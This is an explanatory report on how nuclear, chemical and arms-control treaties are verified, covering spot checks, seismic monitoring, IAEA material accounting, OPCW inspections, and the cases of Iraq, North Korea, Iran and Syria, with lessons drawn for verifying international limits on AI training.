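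Inspectors verified the missile declarations through spot checks. Up to ten times a year, they could visit a base where the other side kept deployed weapons, pick a missile and count the warheads under covers that hid their design. If a state secretly overloaded a tenth of its missiles and inspectors chose ten at random, they would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one overloaded missile. If the state overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 10%. Spot checks are therefore a good way to expose cheating large enough that it could matter in a war, but they are likely to miss a few extra warheads.

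### Testing the methods before the treaties

Some of these methods were ready because scientists had worked on them before governments agreed to use them. In 1976, 20 years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data. Its members included seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. Governments would decide for themselves whether the exchange was good enough to police a ban.

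The group ran three large trials. In 1984, stations in 37 countries sent each other summary measurements, such as the arrival time and strength of each wave. The summaries left out much of what analysts needed, so in 1991 the stations exchanged complete recordings, which went to four experimental data centres. Reconciling the four centres' results was cumbersome, and the third trial, which began in 1995, used a single centre. The treaty's monitoring system followed that design. Daley cites the group as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but he calls it an imperfect model for AI because it took two decades and could draw on established arms control institutions.

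The Joint Verification Experiments of 1988 addressed a narrower dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty had capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and some American officials believed Soviet tests were exceeding the cap. Many seismologists thought the estimates behind this claim were too high. The hard, old rock under the Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size registers as larger at distant stations.

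The two governments invited each other's scientists to measure one explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Americans favoured using a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. The Soviet side preferred seismology, which did not require foreigners near the bomb. The experiments showed that teams could use the cable method at a rival's test site, and seismologists could use its readings to correct their own estimates. A 1990 protocol provided for both methods, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December. Steiger (2019), in *Joint Verification Experiment*, quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to get to know the American physicists.

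### How much doubt is acceptable?

An American participant in the 1958 test-ban talks told ADST (2016), an oral history archive, that Washington wanted on-site inspection to make any plan "foolproof". By the 1980s American negotiators had a looser standard. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes Paul Nitze, who helped negotiate the INF Treaty, as saying that verification is effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should also reveal patterns of smaller violations. Ten spot checks a year might meet Nitze's standard, but they could never be foolproof.

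In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) uses the test-ban debates to study how governments choose between such standards. Daley draws on her history to argue that instruments alone never determine whether verification is adequate. Their detection limits and known false-alarm rates narrow the range of reasonable opinion, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a treaty can reject it by setting a standard that no instrument can meet.

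Daley gives the example of the dispute over muffled nuclear tests, in which both sides used sound physics but neither could derive from it how strict verification had to be. An explosion in a large underground cavity sends out weaker seismic waves than one packed tightly in rock. How far a country could exploit this to cheat depended on the local geology, whether it could dig the cavity unnoticed, and whether radioactive gas would leak out. Opponents of a complete ban assumed that all of this would go well for the cheat, and rejected the ban because cheating remained possible. Supporters emphasised the practical difficulties and the consequences of being caught.

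Seismology has improved enormously since 1963, but governments still disagree about suspected tests because they now argue about smaller explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at that time. In a statement reproduced by the Deep Cuts Commission, the head of the treaty organisation said that the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, that these events were far smaller, and that the data could not establish their cause. The 500-tonne threshold is a tenth of the one that worried Washington in 1963. The treaty allows on-site inspections to resolve such cases, but only after it enters into force, which it has not.

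Daley expects the same dispute over any limit on AI training. Negotiators would have to decide what size of undeclared training run the parties must be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability. Opponents could cite any conceivable way to evade the limit as proof that the agreement was worthless.

Panda and his co-author James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, drew lessons for AI from this history in September 2026. They advise against worst-case thinking, which governments are prone to when they are unsure what an adversary can do. They call definitions and mechanics annoying but critical. The INF negotiators found this when a banned missile and a permitted one shared a first stage. They also want technical work to begin now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, including assembling technical advisers and starting an exchange among verification experts. They warn,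 however, that even excellent technical work may never lead to a diplomatic agreement or a lasting institution.

The history supports the advice to prepare early, since the seismologists' system was available when governments wanted a test ban. It is less reassuring about timing. Daley suggests short, repeated cycles of testing for AI, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises among developers, chip makers and independent scientists. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from a Vienna research centre, warns that while arms control is stalled, future negotiators may lose the capacity to design verification that is technically sound and acceptable to every party.

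### The conditions behind the agreements, and their collapse

The superpowers had advantages that parties to an AI agreement may lack. By the 1970s their long-range forces were roughly equal, and each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. A few hidden missiles would not have changed that, so both could accept imperfect detection. Daley doubts that an AI race would offer the same reassurance. If one country expects a lead in AI to become permanent, it has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival.

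Ownership was also simpler, because governments owned the missiles and were the only lawful customers for them. They could therefore open even a private contractor's factory to foreign inspectors without exposing products sold to a mass market. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language account of an essay that Panda wrote with Chris LaRoche, contrasts this with AI, which is built mostly by private companies for commercial reasons. Most of these agreements also had only two parties that mattered, and each could respond to a breach without anyone else's approval.

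Even under these conditions, the record is mixed. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001, as the treaty had provided, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American intelligence detected the suspected breach in both cases. The Soviet Union corrected the first when it wanted better relations with Washington, but relations were deteriorating during the second dispute.

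Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, almost six years before the treaty expired, and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that both governments nevertheless continued to observe the limits. In January 2025 the US State Department found that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during 2024. It had high confidence, however, that there had been no large-scale violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The sceptics' premise that rivals do not keep limits they cannot verify is therefore too strong if verification means inspection. Each state still had satellites and other intelligence, which Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, considered good enough to show whether Russia was breaking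 its promises. This was an easy test of compliance without inspections, though, because both states' forces were already within the limits when inspections stopped.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally answered a Russian offer to observe the limits for another year. President Trump wanted a new treaty. His officials objected that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. Neither objection concerned a failure to detect cheating. Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. China refused to join disarmament talks, arguing that the two larger nuclear powers should cut first.

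On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits, but that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before any negotiation. Some older arrangements have outlasted the treaty. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that the United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches and run crisis centres around the clock, and suggests that China could join both.

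Some experts have gone back to counting launchers as the basis for a new limit. In TASS's *Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes that the five established nuclear powers freeze their long-range missiles and bombers. He puts the United States and Russia at fewer than 800 launchers each and China at about 550, and thinks national intelligence could verify the freeze. The European Council on Foreign Relations considers a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for the three largest powers, but warns that it could become unstable without formal verification. Satellites could probably verify the number of launchers, as they did after SALT I. But they would not show whether a missile in an existing silo had gained warheads, and Gottemoeller told the US Senate in February that Russia could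 add them quickly if the old limits lapsed.

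## How do inspectors check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian?

IAEA inspectors check that nobody is taking nuclear material to make a bomb. They mostly visit power stations, laboratories and fuel plants in states that have promised not to own nuclear weapons, whereas the Cold War treaties limited weapons that both sides openly owned. Governments settled on this inspection system after the Soviet Union rejected a much stronger one.

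### International ownership

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It built on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which had proposed an international authority. The authority would own or manage every activity that led directly to a bomb, such as enriching uranium (raising its share of the explosive isotope, uranium-235), and would license safer work. The report had rejected inspection of national plants partly because an inspector who found an enrichment plant would have to guess what its owner meant to do with it. If no government could lawfully run such a plant, finding one would prove a violation.

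Baruch added a provision that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, wanted existing bombs destroyed before controls began. It also refused to give up its veto or to let foreigners run part of its industry. In December the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. Better terms might not have saved it, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, which produced a Soviet bomb in 1949.

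President Eisenhower proposed a looser arrangement in 1953. Governments would own their nuclear plants and share civilian technology, and an international agency would check how they used it. The IAEA opened in 1957 on that basis, although the 1946 report had called it unworkable to leave the dangerous plants under national control.

### The bargain of 1968

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, the states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised not to help others acquire one and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty does not forbid them to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing), although either process can supply the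 explosive for a bomb. They may also take uranium out of safeguards for some military uses, such as powering a submarine, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

These duties are unequal. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspection only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspection of particular items. Even so, the IAEA reports that 191 states had some form of safeguards agreement in force by June 2025.

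Industrial countries without the bomb had reasons to resist inspections. West Germany, whose officials feared industrial espionage by Soviet inspectors, played a large part in negotiating the rules. The standard agreement that followed limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" within each plant. But the same officials also thought inspections could give the Soviet Union, which feared a German bomb, less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany was not secretly building one. They made this argument in private talks with the United States, so it was not just a way to sell the treaty to voters. They probably had other motives too, since West Germany depended on American protection and could not easily refuse.

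### From declaration to referral

Under IAEA safeguards, a state first declares its nuclear material and submits the design of each plant, starting when it decides to build one. Inspectors then compare the design with the building. Mines are exempt from the full procedure, which starts once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

A plant's operator measures the nuclear material that arrives, leaves and remains, and the state reports the figures. Inspectors put seals on containers and reactors that should stay shut, and install cameras to record what happens between visits. If a seal is intact when they return, they don't have to measure the contents again.

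During an inspection, inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory. They usually check a random selection, because measuring everything would take too long. The IAEA lists tricks they have to guard against, including dummy fuel assemblies, falsified shipping records and material borrowed from another plant for the visit. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 at over 1,400 facilities (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*), which averages about ten days for each.

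If inspectors find a serious discrepancy, or a state keeps them out, the director general reports it to the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors. The board can find the state in breach and refer it to the Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. Only the council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

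### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment first, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. A bomb can contain less than these planning figures, as the Nagasaki bomb did with about 6 kg of plutonium.

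Inspectors also have to detect missing nuclear material early enough for other states to act. Their target detection times roughly match how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material taken | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
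| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, a well-prepared state that took metal just after an inspection could finish the parts before the next monthly visit. The goals therefore give other governments some warning in most cases, but not necessarily in the worst one.

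### Ten bombs inside a 1% error

For each accounting period, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a power station this should be zero, because fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases are harder. Some material sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste, and every measurement has an error. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel, ships 7,900 kg and finds 360 kg at the end:

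300 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 360 = 40 kg

A 40 kg discrepancy in a plant's plutonium accounts equals five significant quantities, but it may be only measurement error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its accounts, which on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The 1% is a standard deviation, so it can be used to calculate how much missing material the accounts alone could detect. If the IAEA accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would raise the alarm only when the accounts showed more than about 132 kg missing. A state that took 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than a state that took nothing. A state would have to take about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs, before the chance of detection reached 95%.

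Closing the accounts every month would help. The plant would handle about 667 kg in that time, so a 1% error would be less than 7 kg, and the chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg in a single month would rise to about a third. But a 5% false-alarm rate each month would produce at least one false alarm in almost half of all years. A patient state could also take a little each month, and measuring more often wouldn't correct an instrument that always reads slightly low.

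Inspectors make up for this measurement error by watching the routes through which plutonium could leave. Used fuel is so radioactive that a reprocessing plant handles it behind thick concrete with few openings. Cameras and radiation detectors cover those openings, and seals cover the stores. If nothing has passed the detectors, an apparent shortfall of 40 kilograms is more likely to be a measurement error than a theft. Inspectors check the plant's design early because a hidden pipe would let plutonium bypass every detector. When a camera fails or a seal breaks, the agency loses what it calls "continuity of knowledge" and has to measure the material again, with the same 1% error at a large plant.

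Researchers dispute how well this works at the largest plants. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that technical and political obstacles kept the IAEA from meeting its own goals at big plutonium plants. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded against Diversion*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, revisits his finding. *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas, made a similar charge. The project was campaigning against the spread of such plants, but the IAEA's own error figures support much of its concern. The problem is much smaller at ordinary reactors, where inspectors can count the fuel.

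### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Even careful accounting of declared material cannot detect a bomb programme that operates elsewhere. Iraq joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding any diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, with much wider powers from the Security Council, they discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnets. Some of the secret work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Before the war, inspectors had been limited to the points that the government had declared, under the same rules that protected West German industry from spies.

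Iraq also came close to defeating the safeguards at its declared site. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to have a bomb before inspectors could stop it. The Gulf War interrupted the work.

The IAEA had been checking whether states' declarations were correct. From 1993 it worked on ways to check that they were also complete, and in 1997 its board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on its uranium mines and on activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes at a few hours' notice, and swab surfaces for dust. Enrichment leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away, so a swab can reveal work that stopped years earlier.

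The protocol allows the agency to state that it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work anywhere in a country. When it does, inspectors can visit some facilities there less often. But the protocol is voluntary, and the states with the most to hide have the least reason to accept it. By June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force.

### North Korea and the limits of detection

Inspectors found a discrepancy in North Korea's first declaration, made in 1992. The government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation, but laboratory analysis of samples from the plant pointed to several operations, and so to more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like hidden waste stores. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

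North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after talks with the United States, and a 1994 deal froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The agency had detected the problem 13 years before the test, far earlier than its timeliness goals require. But North Korea did not face a response that it feared more than it valued the bomb. The treaty also allows any member to leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state can therefore build up nuclear skills and plants lawfully, then leave the treaty and keep them.

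### Iran since the bombing

Iran has been a test of the system for more than 20 years. In 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there. The IAEA then found Iran in breach of its obligations. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme and accept extra inspections in return for relief. The United States left that deal in 2018. Inspectors confirmed that Iran kept to the terms at first, but it reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

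Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives the IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stockpile, dated 13 June, as 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, so Iran would probably enrich the stockpile further before building one, but most of the enrichment work is already done.

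In July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran by letter that the agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity of such material within a month (IAEA, 2025). In November 2026, 17 months after the strikes, inspectors still had not seen the stockpile. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran has refused access to the bombed plants throughout and has not said what happened to the uranium.

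Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances (IAEA, 2026). The two sides agreed on procedures for inspections in Cairo that September, and by November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites. Another war began in February 2026, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. Grossi expected inspections to resume after a memorandum to end the war (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but by late November 2026 they had not.

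The Board of Governors referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, its first such referral in 20 years. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency as unable to conclude "that there has been no diversion". This is not an accusation, since the uranium may still be under the rubble. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. Iran, Russia and China reject that reading. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, they said in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones. Russia and China can each veto any new sanctions.

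### What makes nuclear safeguards possible

Safeguards work largely because of the nature of the material. A state cannot make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are scarce, hard to produce and radioactive enough for instruments to identify. Removing either from a store also leaves a gap in the accounts, although measurement errors can hide a small one. Inspectors can look for that gap without judging what the government intends. This partly answers the objection of 1946, but it works only for material the inspectors know about.

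The number of places to inspect is also manageable. About 1,400 facilities worldwide are under inspection, and most hold fuel that inspectors can count. Civilian uses are limited too. A country that wants nuclear electricity can buy its fuel abroad, so it doesn't need the most dangerous plants. Anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" has to find substitutes for these advantages.

States have accepted so much access partly because nuclear technology has low integration, so inspectors see little beyond it. But they do see the nuclear sites, which matters to a government that expects an attack on them. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in November 2026 that his country had built underground sites because of the threat of attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear sites* (2026). If Iran still has its enriched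 uranium, telling inspectors where it is could also help Israel and the United States target it. West Germany accepted inspectors partly because it thought they would make an attack less likely, but Iran has reason to fear they would make one more likely.

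## What happened when the dangerous technology was spread through ordinary industry?

Governments banned chemical and biological weapons even though equipment that makes pesticides or vaccines can also make these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened in 1993 and took effect in 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit private factories around the world.

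Earlier arms control treaties had mostly limited finished weapons, which satellites could often detect, but satellite images could not show what a chemical plant was making. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, concluded that inspectors would need to be able to enter any of tens of thousands of plants. Most belonged to companies that had nothing to do with weapons.

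### A ban defined by purpose

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention defined chemical weapons by what people intend to do with them, because a list of forbidden chemicals would not have worked. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but manufacturers now need it to make plastics. A chemist could also invent a poison that was not on the list. Under the general purpose criterion in Article II, every toxic chemical and every ingredient for making one is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

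Inspectors can measure the quantity of a chemical to help judge its intended use, which they can't observe directly. A laboratory with a few grams of the nerve agent sarin may be testing gas masks, but one with several tonnes is not. Whether a substance is lawful can also depend on the setting. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. In November 2026 Ukraine published a report concluding that Russian forces were using it that way. Britain endorsed that conclusion in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, and said OPCW staff had confirmed that the report's methods met their standards. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

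The biological treaty has a very similar rule, which bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The two treaties therefore differ much less in what they forbid than in how members check compliance.

### One chemical's path through the rules

The chemical treaty outlaws all poisons as weapons, but no inspectorate could monitor every poisonous substance. The treaty therefore has three lists, called schedules, which determine what companies must report and which sites inspectors visit. *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016), written for British companies, explains that the schedules roughly reflect a chemical's commercial use and its relevance to warfare. Plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals also face inspection, because their equipment is versatile.

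| Group | Example | Site must be declared above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sulfur mustard | Separate, stricter rules; a state may hold at most 1 tonne in total | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
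| Unlisted organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

Some of the more dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals have lower thresholds than thiodiglycol. Unlisted chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine must be declared above 30 tonnes a year instead of 200.

Thiodiglycol is a liquid used in ballpoint ink, in textile dyeing and to make rubbery plastics, according to Haz-Map, a database of hazardous substances. One chemical reaction turns it into sulfur mustard, or mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses the two as an example of a Schedule 2 ingredient and the Schedule 1 weapon made from it.

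The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part VII* sets the rules for a company that uses thiodiglycol to make ink. If the company uses 800 kg a year, nobody has to declare the factory, although the government still reports national totals. If it uses 4 tonnes, the government must declare the factory's address and owner, how much thiodiglycol it used and for what, and how much the company expects to use next year.

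At 12 tonnes, the factory can also be inspected. Inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice, can stay for up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to more, and can come at most twice a year. They compare the company's records with the declaration and may follow the pipes from the storage tanks to the reaction vessels. They also take samples to check for undeclared chemicals, since the factory should contain no mustard gas.

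The company may sell thiodiglycol only to buyers in states that have joined the treaty. This rule addressed a known problem. In 1989 Alcolac, a Baltimore chemical company, pleaded guilty to an export offence over thiodiglycol bound for Iran. Governments must also report how much of the chemical they trade with each country, so a shipment that appears in the exporter's figures but not the importer's will raise questions.

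The thresholds make the system affordable, but a factory that stays just below a tonne of thiodiglycol a year never appears in a site declaration. This gap matters little if the danger is an army, because armies need much larger quantities. The powers of the Second World War stockpiled thousands of tonnes of mustard and nerve agents. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo needed only a few litres of impure sarin to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Against terrorist groups, the treaty relies on each member to criminalise chemical weapons and enforce the law.

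Inspections are also infrequent. In its statement, Britain welcomed a return to 241 industry inspections in the OPCW's 2027 budget. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are liable to inspection, so if inspectors chose at random, a given site would have about a 5% chance of a visit each year and a 39% chance over ten years, but they visit riskier sites more often. The OPCW had reached its 3,000th industry inspection by 2018, according to an announcement carried in Diplomat Magazine. The visits completed that day found every site in compliance, which could mean that companies obey the rules or that violators work at undeclared sites.

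### How a factory keeps its secrets

To deal with undeclared sites, the treaty lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can block an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part X*, the accused government learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108.

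Four and a half days is long enough to clean equipment or burn documents. But before the inspectors get inside, they can take soil, air and waste-water samples at the perimeter and examine vehicles leaving the site, though not people or private cars. A cheat would therefore have to remove the evidence without sending it past the inspectors or leaving traces in the drains.

Once inside, the inspectors work under "managed access". The host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or the substances they break down into. It may also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, but they choose which ones, and the host can't know their choice in advance. If they can enter 5 of 20 buildings, they have a 25% chance of picking the one that matters. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by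 other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. In routine inspections, an agreement negotiated for each factory serves much the same purpose.

Chemical companies helped design these protections. In 1989 Will Carpenter of the chemical company Monsanto said that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". American manufacturers then joined the drafting and ran seven trial inspections at their own plants, according to a White House fact sheet (FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*). At a 1997 hearing recorded in the US Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Fred Webber of the Chemical Manufacturers Association testified that the treaty now gave companies the protection they needed. The White House expected only about 140 American companies to face routine inspections.

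Kathleen Bailey, of a US nuclear weapons laboratory, disagreed. In a mock inspection of a rocket-fuel plant, her laboratory had learned classified details of the fuel and how the plant made it by analysing samples collected outside the building, so covering the equipment inside would have made no difference. She added that someone could still learn such secrets from an analysing instrument after it had been cleaned, and that an inspector could smuggle out a sample in a pen. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, replied that the Pentagon had developed procedures to limit what inspectors could learn from the instruments. Bailey answered that these procedures wouldn't help if inspectors could take samples secretly and analyse them elsewhere.

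Managed access therefore reduces the trade-off between transparency and security but does not remove it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the extra risk might be marginal, because spies already had many other ways to steal industrial secrets. The industry's approval is also weaker evidence than it looks, because companies had a commercial reason to support the treaty. If the United States had stayed out, its companies would have lost the right to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with members. Webber's association said this would affect $500–600 million of trade a year.

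No member appears ever to have used a challenge inspection. BIS, the US bureau that escorts inspectors at American factories, reported in an undated guide that none had taken place anywhere in the world. Members have had reason to request one, since the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. But an accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site, and an inspection that found nothing would help clear the accused. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, though it becomes less credible the longer it goes unused.

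### What Syria hid

Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes and have destroyed all of them under OPCW verification. The United States finished last, in 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. The total doesn't include munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), from the Chinese state press, reports that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them and may miss a fifth in 2027.

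Syria shows how misleading a declaration can be. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the treaty that September under American and Russian pressure. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But from 2014 onwards inspectors found gaps in the declaration, and they later established that government forces had kept using sarin and chlorine.

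Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules, because water companies and factories use it in very large quantities. The convention's general purpose criterion defines chemical weapons by intended use, so chlorine became one as soon as Syrian forces intended to drop it on people. The criterion made the attacks illegal but gave inspectors no practical way to prevent them, since no threshold could distinguish a few hundred kilograms meant for weapons from a country's ordinary supply.

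For a time, the OPCW could establish that someone had used chemical weapons but not say who. A joint investigation with the UN named the culprits until Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018 the OPCW's members, among whom Russia had no veto, voted to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself, a power that GKToday's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* also describes. By January 2026 its new investigation team had issued five reports covering seven attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Members also suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done so to any member. Neither measure made President Bashar al-Assad reveal what he had kept.

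Inspectors had known for a decade that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete, but they could not find out what was missing until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government gave them much wider access. The United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* reports that by September 2025 the OPCW had information about more than 100 suspected sites, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria then added a production plant and two storage sites to its declaration, its foreign minister said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. OPCW members restored Syria's rights in July, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs. Of the 26 questions inspectors had raised about the original declaration,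 19 remain open.

### The poison that was on no list

The British government says Russian agents used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Russia denies responsibility. Skripal survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with him, later died from exposure to the nerve agent. Novichoks were not on the schedules at the time, so nobody had a specific duty to declare them, but as with chlorine, the general purpose criterion already made their use as weapons illegal.

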